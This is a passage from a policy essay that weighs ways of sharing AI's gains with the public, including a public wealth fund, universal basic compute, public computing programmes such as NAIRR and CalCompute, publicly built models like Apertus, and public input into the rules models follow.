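The fund would own half of the AI companies, so it would bear half of any fall in their value. If share prices dropped by 50%, the possible yearly payment would fall from about $1,030 to $515, which would hurt families that had come to rely on it. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

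Such a fall is quite possible. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com bubble. In both cases the technology changed the world, but only after many early investors had lost their money. Magness adds that the tax would lower the valuations behind the $7 trillion estimate. Investors would pay less for shares in a company if its directors could lawfully put other goals ahead of investors' returns and Congress had already shown that it would take some of the company's shares.

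A fund can reduce its risk by spreading its investments, as Alaska's does. Under both the 5% offer and the Sanders bill, the fund would start with only a handful of AI stocks, and the Sanders fund could not sell many of them without giving up the votes it is meant to cast. Paying steady dividends therefore conflicts with keeping control, because a fund with only the first goal would sell most of its AI shares and invest broadly.

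The bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but a later Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would face more pressure to do so if every voter were a part-owner.

### Who counts as the public

The fund OpenAI proposed would pay American households, as would the funds proposed earlier by Altman and by Sanders. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, while OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. A translator in Kenya who loses work to an American model would receive nothing from any of these funds.

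Sanders's $350 billion, shared among the world's 8.3 billion people, would give each person only about $42, or two weeks of spending at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people below that line, each would get about $440, or 40% of a year's spending at that level. That would change far more lives than giving every American $1,030, but American politicians are unlikely to win votes by proposing it.

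Bostrom's design avoids the political obstacles by letting foreigners buy shares, which is already partly possible. Since November, anyone with access to a brokerage that trades on the Nasdaq has been able to buy a share of Anthropic for around $90, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Small countries can also buy shares for their citizens, as Norway does through its sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of all shares in the world's listed companies. Bostrom argues that wide ownership would also make peace more likely, because countries that expect to profit from a developer's success have less reason to sabotage it.

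Selling shares to the public spreads the gains unequally, because people can buy only in proportion to what they have. If Anthropic's shares rose tenfold, someone who had invested $100 would gain $900, and someone who had invested $1 million would gain $9 million. The poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth, so the market on its own would leave them with a tiny part of the gains. Much of the growth may also have happened already, in private funding rounds that ordinary people could not join. Buyers would also get little control, since Anthropic's public shareholders cannot elect anyone as long as the founders agree among themselves.

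Foreign investors also depend on the goodwill of the developer's home country, which they could lose quickly. The Sanders bill, for example, would take half of any stake that a Canadian teacher's pension fund held in an AI company and give the proceeds to people in the United States. Bostrom's plan therefore needs something like a treaty or a strong constitutional guarantee, but the host government would have the least reason to honour it when the shares were most valuable.

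In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues distinguish three things that can be shared across borders: the financial proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips and training data. A country that receives chips or expertise can develop systems suited to its own languages and needs and rely less on a foreign supplier, but it could also build something dangerous. Money carries much less of this risk, but it is also the easiest to stop sending, as has happened with foreign aid.

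The OpenAI Foundation holds the largest pool of AI wealth so far that must legally benefit people everywhere. Its stake of about 22% was worth roughly $275 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every person on Earth less than $2, so the Foundation can do more by choosing particular causes, such as diseases that mostly kill people in poor countries. If the US government's 5% stake in OpenAI came out of the Foundation's shares, the Foundation would lose more than a fifth of them, and money that now has to serve all of humanity would go only to Americans.

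## An allotment of compute for every person

A public shareholding would pay people money, but they would still have to buy AI. Sam Altman has suggested universal basic compute, under which everyone would receive an allotment of AI computing power to use, sell or donate. He has raised the idea in interviews and one essay, but has never set out how it would work.

### From a slice of GPT-7 to collective ownership

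In March 2024 Altman predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the world's most precious commodity, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Two months later, on the All-In podcast, he wondered whether the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", with everyone getting a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not yet built. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that people could use their slice, resell it or donate it. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes him as adding, "You own like part of the productivity."

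He returned to the idea in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that OpenAI was open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. In the same sentence he suggested the alternative of making AI as cheap as possible. If that worked, nobody would need an allotment.

In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). He also imagined dividing part of the world's yearly output of tokens equally among all 8 billion people, who could sell their tokens or pool them for a joint project. By March 2026 he was describing a future in which companies sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity (Fortune, 2026). People normally buy a utility's service without owning any part of the utility.

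On April 30, 2026, Altman told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed as strongly in universal basic income. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, he said that a fixed payment could be useful, but that people would need a share in the gains once AI upset the balance between labour and capital. He preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

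The public wealth fund that OpenAI had proposed that month would hold shares, which are very different to own from compute. A share lasts as long as the company does, but an hour of compute is a service that somebody has to use or sell.

### How much there is to share

Epoch AI measures the world's AI compute in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, and a newer chip that can do twice as many calculations per second counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this measures only theoretical performance, and the total includes chips that buyers have received but may not have switched on.

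The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. With 8.3 billion people, each person's equal share is

20.2 million chips × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8.3 billion people ≈ 3.5 minutes of one chip a day.

That comes to about 21 hours a year. Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, but at $2 an hour the share is worth about $43 a year, and at $4 an hour about $85. The lower figure is roughly what each person would get if Senator Sanders's proposed fund split its $350 billion a year equally among everyone in the world.

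Even this is an upper limit, since it hands out every AI chip in the world and leaves none for training models or serving paying customers. A smaller programme, or one for a single country, would give these amounts:

| Who shares | Part of the world's AI chips | Chip time per person per day | Yearly value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All | 3.5 minutes | $43 |
| Everyone | A tenth | 21 seconds | $4.30 |
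| Americans only | A tenth | 8.6 minutes | $104 |

World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that pace continued after March, each person's equal share of all the chips would have reached nearly seven minutes of chip time a day by early December.

A few minutes of chip time goes further than it sounds, because chips serve many users at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, and one reading can serve everyone whose request is in the same batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this to estimate how many tokens the world could produce. It considers only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, and assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The answer depends on how much text the model has to read before it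 writes:

| Text read before each 1,000-token answer | World output per second | Equal share per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | up to 7 million tokens |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 2 million tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 150,000 tokens |

Seven million tokens would cover more than 200 chatbot answers a day, more than most people could read. But 150,000 tokens would cover only about five answers a day from a model that has to read a book-length document or a large computer program each time, as agents often do. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees use an average of about 1 million output tokens a day, assuming requests of the middle length, so an equal share would last one of them two days.

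Tokens are worth far more than chip time at the prices companies charge. By Epoch AI's figures, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or $12 per million. At that price, an allotment of 7 million tokens a month would be worth about $1,000 a year, even though it comes from less than half of the chips whose total time was worth $43 per person. The world's 8.3 billion people could not all sell their allotments for that much, because buyers would have to spend more than $8 trillion a year, over 80 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at their mid-2026 pace. The $12 also has to cover staff, profit and the hours when chips are idle, while Epoch AI's capacity estimate assumes that chips are always in use.

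### Choosing the unit

The law creating an allotment would have to specify what people are entitled to, and the choice matters more each year as chips improve. Epoch AI found that in one year the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, mainly because newer chips produce more tokens per calculation. The table shows how allotments that each began at 1 million tokens a month would have changed over that year.

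| What the law promises | Tokens a month after one year |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of tokens | 1 million |
| Fixed hours of an H100-equivalent | about 1.8 million |
| A fixed share of world capacity | 4.6 million |
| A fixed credit in dollars | 2 million if prices halve, 500,000 if they double |

An allotment set as a share of the world's computing capacity grows automatically as chips improve, but someone has to measure that capacity. Epoch AI says most of its estimates of chip numbers could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. People would probably go to court over a legal entitlement whose size was that uncertain.

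A promise of tokens also has to specify the model, because the supplier could otherwise save money by using a small, cheap one. The $300 that buys 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6 buys only about 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If the law named a particular model, as Altman did with GPT-7, that model would be out of date within a year or two. The law could instead promise the best model on general sale, but the cost would then be hard to predict.

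Credit in dollars avoids these problems, because people can choose a model and pay its market price. It is very close to cash, except that people can spend it only on AI.

Saving is another problem, because idle chip time can't be stored. When someone saves an allotment, the supplier in effect promises to provide extra compute later. If everyone saved for eleven months and used everything in the twelfth, the supplier would need twelve times its normal capacity. Allotments that expire each month would prevent this, but they would also stop a student from saving up for one large research project. Saving a fixed number of tokens also makes little sense when tokens are quickly getting cheaper. Martindale (2026) makes a similar point about AI subscriptions in *The price of AI is crashing*.

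### Who would provide the chips

Altman spoke of a slice of OpenAI's model, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, mainly rents its compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that gave away tokens would have to pay one of these companies for the chip time or leave less for its own research and customers.

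A tenth of the March total is about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times the capacity of the largest AI data centre in late May 2026. According to Epoch AI, a data centre with about 700,000 H100-equivalents cost $35 billion. At that price, the scheme would need about $100 billion of buildings and chips to give each person on Earth 21 seconds a day on one H100-equivalent. If the world total grew 2.6-fold the next year, the scheme would have to add another 3.2 million H100-equivalents to keep its share at a tenth.

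A government could rent this capacity with tax revenue, or require the owners of large data centres to set aside part of theirs. The second method is a tax paid in chip time. It would keep the cost out of the government's budget, but the owners would try to pass it on to their customers. A worldwide scheme has the same political difficulty as a worldwide dividend, because American companies own most of the chips and most of the recipients would be people in other countries.

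If developers provided the allotment voluntarily, people would depend on the companies' goodwill. Weeks argues that such private schemes risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and calls for legislation and progressive taxes instead. A legal right to compute would partly answer this objection, since a company could not withdraw the allotment when money ran short.

### Selling, and Russia's vouchers

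Altman wants people to be able to sell their compute. Russia tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned companies. From October 1992, each of about 148 million people could collect one voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for a small fee. They could exchange it for shares at auctions, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

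Most Russians had no way to judge what a factory or an oil company was worth, and prices rose more than twentyfold in 1992, so many families needed money at once. Dealers bought vouchers in the street, often for the equivalent of $10 or $20. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, calculated in their book *Privatizing Russia* that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion at voucher prices. The gas company Gazprom was worth about $250 million at the price set in its share auction, and about $40 billion on the stock market in 1997. People who sold early missed this gain, and so did many who trusted the investment funds, because many of the funds failed or disappeared.

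Vouchers were only one reason ownership became so concentrated. At most companies, managers and workers could buy 51% of the votes on favourable terms, and managers later bought out many of the workers. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the government money and ended up with its stakes in oil and metal companies.

A compute allotment would be safer than a Russian voucher in one respect, because someone who sells January's compute still receives February's. A family that sold its voucher, a single claim on a lasting asset, had nothing left. The same problem would arise if people could sell all their future allotments at once. An investor who wants a 10% return would pay up to $430 for a payment of $43 a year, but a family facing eviction might sell it for $100. If compute later became very valuable, brokers would own the rights to it. The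 law could let people sell each month's compute but forbid them to sell or borrow against the entitlement itself, as the United States already does with Social Security pensions.

Monthly sales could still concentrate the use of compute, because the people willing to pay most would mainly be those who already use a lot. They also pose a security problem. Seger and colleagues note that restricting compute can stop malicious people from building or modifying powerful models, so the risks of giving out large amounts need to be weighed carefully. A criminal group that could not rent a large cluster openly might try to assemble one from thousands of small purchases, so brokers would have to check the identity of anyone buying in bulk.

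### Compute or cash

If people can sell their allotment, it is worth about its market price to them, less the broker's fee. Someone given $43 in cash could buy the same 21 hours of chip time or spend the money on groceries. Cash therefore gives people the same options as a sellable allotment, with less trouble. Giving out compute also would not create more chips. Most people would sell, mostly to the companies that already use the chips, so the chips would be used much as before. The scheme would amount to a cash payment funded by whoever supplied the compute.

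If people cannot sell their allotment, its value depends on who they are. A programmer who already spends $43 a year on AI can spend that money on something else. A small business that could not afford an agent may gain more than $43 from using one. But more than 2 billion people do not use the internet, and the allotment is worth nothing to them until they have a connection and a device. A ban on sales would favor people with skills and projects, who tend to be better off already.

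OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman started, ran one of the largest American trials of what people do with free money. Altman put $14 million into it, according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. From November 2020 to October 2023, OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line.

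Recipients' households spent about $310 a month more than comparison households, with the largest increases for food, housing and transport. Recipients also gave more money to relatives and friends. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. The payments came to $12,000 a year, so recipients were still much better off.

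These results are the best available evidence of what low-income Americans would do with an allotment they could sell. They would probably sell it and spend the money on food, rent and car repairs. The evidence is imperfect because the trial paid $12,000 a year, about 280 times the value of an equal share of the world's chips, and participants knew the payments would stop after three years. The trial also took place when people could still find jobs, so it does not show how people would live on such payments if AI had replaced most work.

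One result supports Altman's turn from income to ownership. The recipients' savings rose, but so did their debts, and their net worth hardly changed. Three years of cash made their lives somewhat easier without giving them a lasting stake in anything. But Altman objects to a fixed payment, and a government could instead tie payments to national income or to revenue from taxes on AI. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers basic income a possible response to large and permanent job losses, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

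### Protection against rising prices

Supporters of allotting compute can reply that a cash payment may not buy enough of it in future. If the rental price rose from $2 to $6 an hour, $43 would buy only about 7 hours, while someone with an allotment would still have about 21 hours, worth $128 at the new price.

Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But if demand keeps growing faster than supply, Epoch AI expects people who want the most advanced capabilities to pay more, while ordinary users move to smaller, cheaper models. These smaller models will soon match today's best, but a freelance designer competing with firms that use next year's best could still fall behind. An allotment would protect this designer if it covered the most advanced models and was large enough for professional work.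 A cash payment that rose with the price of compute would do the same.

The allotment is less useful as insurance against losing a job, because it would tend to be worth the least when the most people needed it. If chips become so plentiful that the rental price falls to 50 cents an hour, AI can replace many more workers cheaply, but each worker's 21 hours of chip time are worth only $11. If chips stay scarce and the price rises to $6, the allotment is worth much more, but employers have less reason to replace people. A fixed share of world capacity would work better. If the price fell to 50 cents because there were ten times as many chips, each person would have 213 hours, worth about $107.

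### Compute as capital

Altman's remark about owning part of the productivity suggests another argument, that compute is productive capital while people merely spend cash. Someone could use their allotment to run an AI agent and live on what it earned. Suppose an agent uses $10 of compute to translate a document that a customer will pay $15 for. But everyone else with an allotment can run the same agent, so competition will push the price of translation down towards $10. People will earn more than the cost of the compute only if they add something scarce, such as specialist knowledge, good data or customers who trust them. The rest will do about as well by selling their compute.

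An allotment also doesn't grow in value the way a successful company does. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "universal basic capital", which would give each person a right to part of the income from capital, for instance through shares in AI companies. A company can reinvest its profits in new chips and research, so its shareholders benefit as the technology improves. But if world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a person who owns a chip will see its share of the total fall by about 94% in three years. An allotment defined as a share of world capacity avoids this, but it requires someone else to keep paying for new chips.

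### Whose rules the model follows

An allotment gives its holder access, and money if they can sell it, but no say in how developers design their models. Someone with a million tokens from OpenAI's models has no more influence over what those models refuse to do than a person using a free chatbot.

Chip time gives people somewhat more freedom, because they can use it to run a downloadable model such as Kimi K2.6 under their own instructions, or retrain the model to behave differently. But this does not change the models that their employer, bank or government uses.

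*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations that control compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. Giving everyone some compute might not spread that control, because these organisations have enormous amounts of it in one place. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its 2025 model Grok 4. If chips achieve 40% of their top speed, about 8 million people would have to pool a full year's allotment to match that run, even if the allotments used every AI chip in the world. If the allotments used only a tenth of the world's chips, it would take 80 million people. They would need far more compute for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

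A large organisation could represent allotment holders as a trade union represents workers. It might bargain with developers by refusing to sell compute to those that ignored its demands, which would give it leverage while chips are scarce. But members would give up income during a dispute, and any member who sold independently would weaken the organisation's bargaining position. Members would also need a way to agree on what to demand.

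## Public computing programmes and a right to use AI

Nobody has yet received an allotment of universal basic compute, but governments already give chip time to researchers, and companies give chatbot answers to anyone who signs up. Free or cheap access to AI can take three forms, which differ in who can refuse it or take it away:

- An entitlement belongs to everyone who meets a simple test, such as living in the country. A library card works this way. The librarian does not ask whether a reader deserves the book, and someone the library wrongly turns away can complain to the council that runs it.
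- A grant goes to applicants whom officials or expert reviewers choose. It usually covers one project and ends with it.
- A free service is a company's offer to the public, and the company can change or withdraw it at any time.

The main public computing programmes in the United States, Britain, the European Union and India all require an application. None gives an ordinary resident a right to use AI.

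### Who gets public computing power

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) provides researchers and teachers with computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Approved users pay nothing, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

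Companies provide much of what NAIRR hands out. UIDP, an association of universities and businesses, put the pilot's resources at $30 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) plus $80 million a year in kind from industry. NSF lists $24 million of computing from Nvidia, $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, and up to $1 million of credits from OpenAI for research on safety and social effects. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100 chips, according to Brooks (2025), which equals 114 chips running for a year and would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour. These gifts help, but a researcher who studies OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits still depends on the company's goodwill.

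Public funding can also be withdrawn. From April 2025 NSF cancelled many of its research grants, including some on detecting deepfakes, after the Trump administration's cost-cutting team judged them too focused on diversity. NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), and NSF is now making it permanent. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, which covers coordination, a web portal and training but not a large new stock of chips. A separate NSF programme will put $100 million into state and regional computing hubs.

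Britain's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Salmon (2026) writes in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that the government has pledged more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. The programme's first evaluation, published in late November 2026, covers its set-up and early operation. The European Union's "AI factories" each combine a supercomputer with technical help for researchers and young companies.

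India owns few of the chips in its scheme. Private cloud companies supply them at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. The largest early award gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, the use of 4,096 H100 chips to train a model for Indian languages.

The table compares the programmes with the largest private data centre. The American chip count and the European budget come from California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for a public computing cluster in California.

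| Programme | AI chips | Public money | Who can apply | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | $30 million for the pilot, $35 million for the new centre | Researchers and educators | Free |
| California: CalCompute | None yet | None yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| UK: AI Research Resource | About 5,400 in Isambard-AI, its larger first machine | £250 million at first, over £1 billion more pledged | Universities, companies and public bodies | Free to successful applicants |
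| EU: AI factories | About 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest machine | €7 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | Researchers and companies | Free for researchers |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 of several kinds in late 2025 | About $1.2 billion over five years, including other AI projects | Researchers, start-ups, students and public bodies | About 70 cents an hour |
| Largest private data centre, May 2026 | About 700,000 H100-equivalents | None counted here | Its owner decides | Its owner decides |

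NAIRR has less than 1% of the capacity of that private building, and India's whole scheme has about 5%, if every chip counts as an H100. NAIRR would need at least four years to supply as much computing as xAI used to train Grok 4, even if it served nobody else.

Britain's planned expansion may not close the gap. World AI compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that pace it would grow almost 120-fold in five years, so a public programme that grew twentyfold would end with about a sixth of its original share. Rising hardware prices also make the gap harder to close. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that the number of American researchers who need advanced computing and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

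University research can be worth funding without matching Grok 4. With a few dozen chips, a team can study how small models learn or train one to read medical scans. But a programme this small has to turn people away, and reviewers will favour applicants who already know how to write a proposal. Reviewing proposals is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it works poorly for giving the public access.

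### CalCompute, a public cluster without a budget

California has not yet built a public computing cluster, but its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a framework for one. The cluster, "CalCompute", would be a publicly owned cloud service, preferably belonging to the University of California. Under the text passed by the Legislature, a consortium of 14 members must recommend who could use CalCompute, how to run it and how to pay for it. Four members would come from universities and laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public interest groups, and four would be technical experts. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027.

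This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money for it. CalCompute was missing from the state budget after the May 2026 revision, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Supporters then formed a consortium themselves, with approval from the state's Government Operations Agency, that includes researchers from seven California universities. In Manifund's *calcompute framework report research funding*, a nonprofit working on the report asked for donations to pay for the research.

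The law gave elected officials a part in choosing the members so that people outside universities would have a say. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, wants communities to have "some kind of sense of control" over the technology. The volunteers may well write a good report, but they appointed themselves, which is an awkward way to start giving communities that sense of control.

In November a report by the Government Operations Agency recommended a narrower purpose for CalCompute, which independent researchers would use to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent safety verifiers would fund it. This would make access a modest form of oversight, since the public would learn about dangers from people whom the developers do not pay. Researchers can run a downloadable model on a public machine, but they need a developer's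 cooperation to examine a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

California's public institutions are buying AI services from private companies. State agencies can use Anthropic's Claude at half price under a deal announced in June, and the University of California announced a new agreement with OpenAI in November. The university's previous contract cost at least $10 per user per month, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The state's community colleges, which have roughly 2 million students, have asked for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. At $10 a month, ChatGPT for all those students would cost about $240 million a year. The colleges could negotiate a much lower price for that many users. Their own system would also have running costs and probably weaker models, but the difference in cost is big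 enough to justify a trial.

### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a "Right to AI" as well as a public wealth fund. The right would ensure that schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities could afford to use capable models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the company, writes that under the proposal governments would treat access to AI as they treat access to electricity and the internet, and might subsidise it.

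A right in the usual sense requires someone who must provide the thing and a remedy for people who don't get it. Affordable access to AI is closer to a policy goal. To make it an entitlement, a legislature would have to decide which models people can use, how much use each person gets, and who pays when a supplier raises its price.

OpenAI argues more broadly that access to AI spreads power. Its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), write in *Built for broad benefit* that AI should be available to everyone "to use as much as they need", and that society is safer when many people hold power than when a few companies or governments do. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and they compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s.

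The history of rural electricity only partly supports relying on companies. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had power from the grid, because private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives, which wired much of the countryside over the next two decades. Customers owned the cooperatives and, unlike OpenAI's users, elected the boards, so they gained a say in the service as well as access to it.

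AI is much easier to distribute than electricity, however, because anyone with a phone and a connection can use it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that lower prices attract more users, whose payments fund better models and more efficient computing, which allow further price cuts. In July the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. For someone who asks 30 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer, the monthly cost fell from $4.50 to 90 cents. The same use of GPT-5.6 Terra, whose price fell by only 20%, costs $9.

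OpenAI's models reach more than a billion active users, over a million times the number of teams and educators that NAIRR has served. If access matters most, the company deserves a great deal of credit. The price cut also shows how a public subsidy could be wasted, since a government that signed a long contract in June would have paid five times the August price.

Free access still depends on the company's business. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on American users with free accounts, who could turn them off only by paying for an ad-free plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI's own staff also use AI very differently from someone with a free chatbot. Friar writes that agents produce 99.8% of the tokens the company generates internally each week. Someone with a few free questions a day has access to AI, but a firm with hundreds of agents can do far more with it.

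Salvaggio mainly objects that OpenAI helped defeat a bill containing much of what it now recommends. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety audits and incident reports, and it included an earlier version of CalCompute. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Salvaggio also notes that the paper goes straight from underserved communities to a request that governments help expand the energy supply AI companies need.

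In a letter at the time to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation, or to details of the bill, rather than to its general aims. Gardels is also wary of OpenAI's self-interest, but thinks the paper deserves attention because it is more ambitious than anything public institutions have produced.

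OpenAI's critics are right that it has been inconsistent, but its opposition does not explain why California still has no public cluster. Under SB 1047, the CalCompute report would have been due to the California Legislature by January 2026. SB 53 moved the date to January 2027, so the veto of SB 1047 delayed the plan by about a year. The state then left CalCompute out of the budget. OpenAI could easily answer its critics by supporting funding for CalCompute next year.

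### Models built by public bodies

A public cluster still leaves people dependent on whoever makes the models. Supporters of "public AI" want public bodies to build and run models, much as some countries run public broadcasters alongside private ones. Switzerland has gone furthest towards a general-purpose public model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. They left out data from websites that had opted out of AI training, and published the model with its training methods and instructions for rebuilding the data.

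Anyone can download Apertus, run it on their own machines and change it. A hospital that runs it this way does not have to send patients' records to a company, and no supplier can later withdraw the hospital's copy. Researchers can trace what the model learned back to its training text, which they cannot do with ChatGPT. The Swiss public has no direct vote on how Apertus behaves, but its makers answer to public institutions rather than investors.

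The larger version has 70 billion adjustable numbers. Training takes roughly six calculations for each of these numbers and each token, so the total is

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Renting enough H100s for this would cost around $10 million at $2 an hour each. NAIRR could finish such a run in a few weeks. Training Grok 4 took about 80 times as many calculations, so a public body competing at that level would need something like $800 million for the final run alone. Experiments would cost far more, since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The European Union could afford this if it made it a priority, but it would have to keep paying as private developers moved ahead, and compete with them for staff.

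Apertus was well behind the best private models when it appeared, and the gap has since widened. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that is good enough to translate a letter about housing benefit or summarise a council meeting will still be good enough after a private company releases a better one, so it can serve a public office for years at a predictable cost. The gap matters much more in competitive work. A tenant's lawyer with a weak model may lose to a landlord's lawyer with a strong one, and a hospital defending its computers needs tools as good as the attackers'. If a public model became the only one that poorer people could use, it might entrench inequality while appearing to reduce it.

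A public body can narrow the gap by running a company's downloadable model, such as Kimi K2.6, and spending its money on chips and support. It would get a stronger model for much less money, but it would know little about the training data, and the company might keep its next model private. Public developers can also choose problems that large companies neglect. Britain's research funder, UKRI, is backing two new university-led laboratories with £60 million. One will make open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways to train AI without enormous data centres. If either succeeds, owning 700,000 chips will be less of an advantage.

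## Ways for the public to decide how models behave

A few public bodies have built their own models, but private companies write the rules for the models most people use. Since 2023, several of these companies have asked members of the public what the rules should be.

### Which decisions, and how much say

A developer makes at least three kinds of decision in which the public might want a part:

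- It writes rules for how the model behaves, such as whether it gives opinions on abortion or writes violent fiction. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own Claude's constitution.
- It decides what users may do with the model. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists political campaigning, surveillance and decisions about employment or housing among the prohibited uses.
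- It decides which customers to serve, for instance whether to sell to an army or a foreign government.

Nearly all the experiments so far have dealt with how models behave. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited its first grants for public input to that subject, though it accepted that usage guidelines and economic effects could also benefit from democratic oversight. Even the rules for behaviour leave gaps. Claude's constitution governs Anthropic's main products, but not necessarily models the company uses only internally or for research.

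The public can also have more or less say in a decision:

- In a consultation, the company asks for opinions and may ignore them.
- When a recommendation must be answered, the company has to accept each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing.
- A binding vote obliges the company to carry out the result.
- A law binds every company it covers, and courts or regulators can punish those that disobey.

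### From a participant's statement to a rule for Claude

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* announced ten $100,000 grants from its nonprofit for experiments in deciding AI's rules democratically, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reported that 85% of one winning team's participants supported a clause calling for regular updates to a policy as AI changes. Few people would object to such a clause, so the result is weak evidence that the method can settle real disagreements. The grants paid for prototypes, and OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to build on them.

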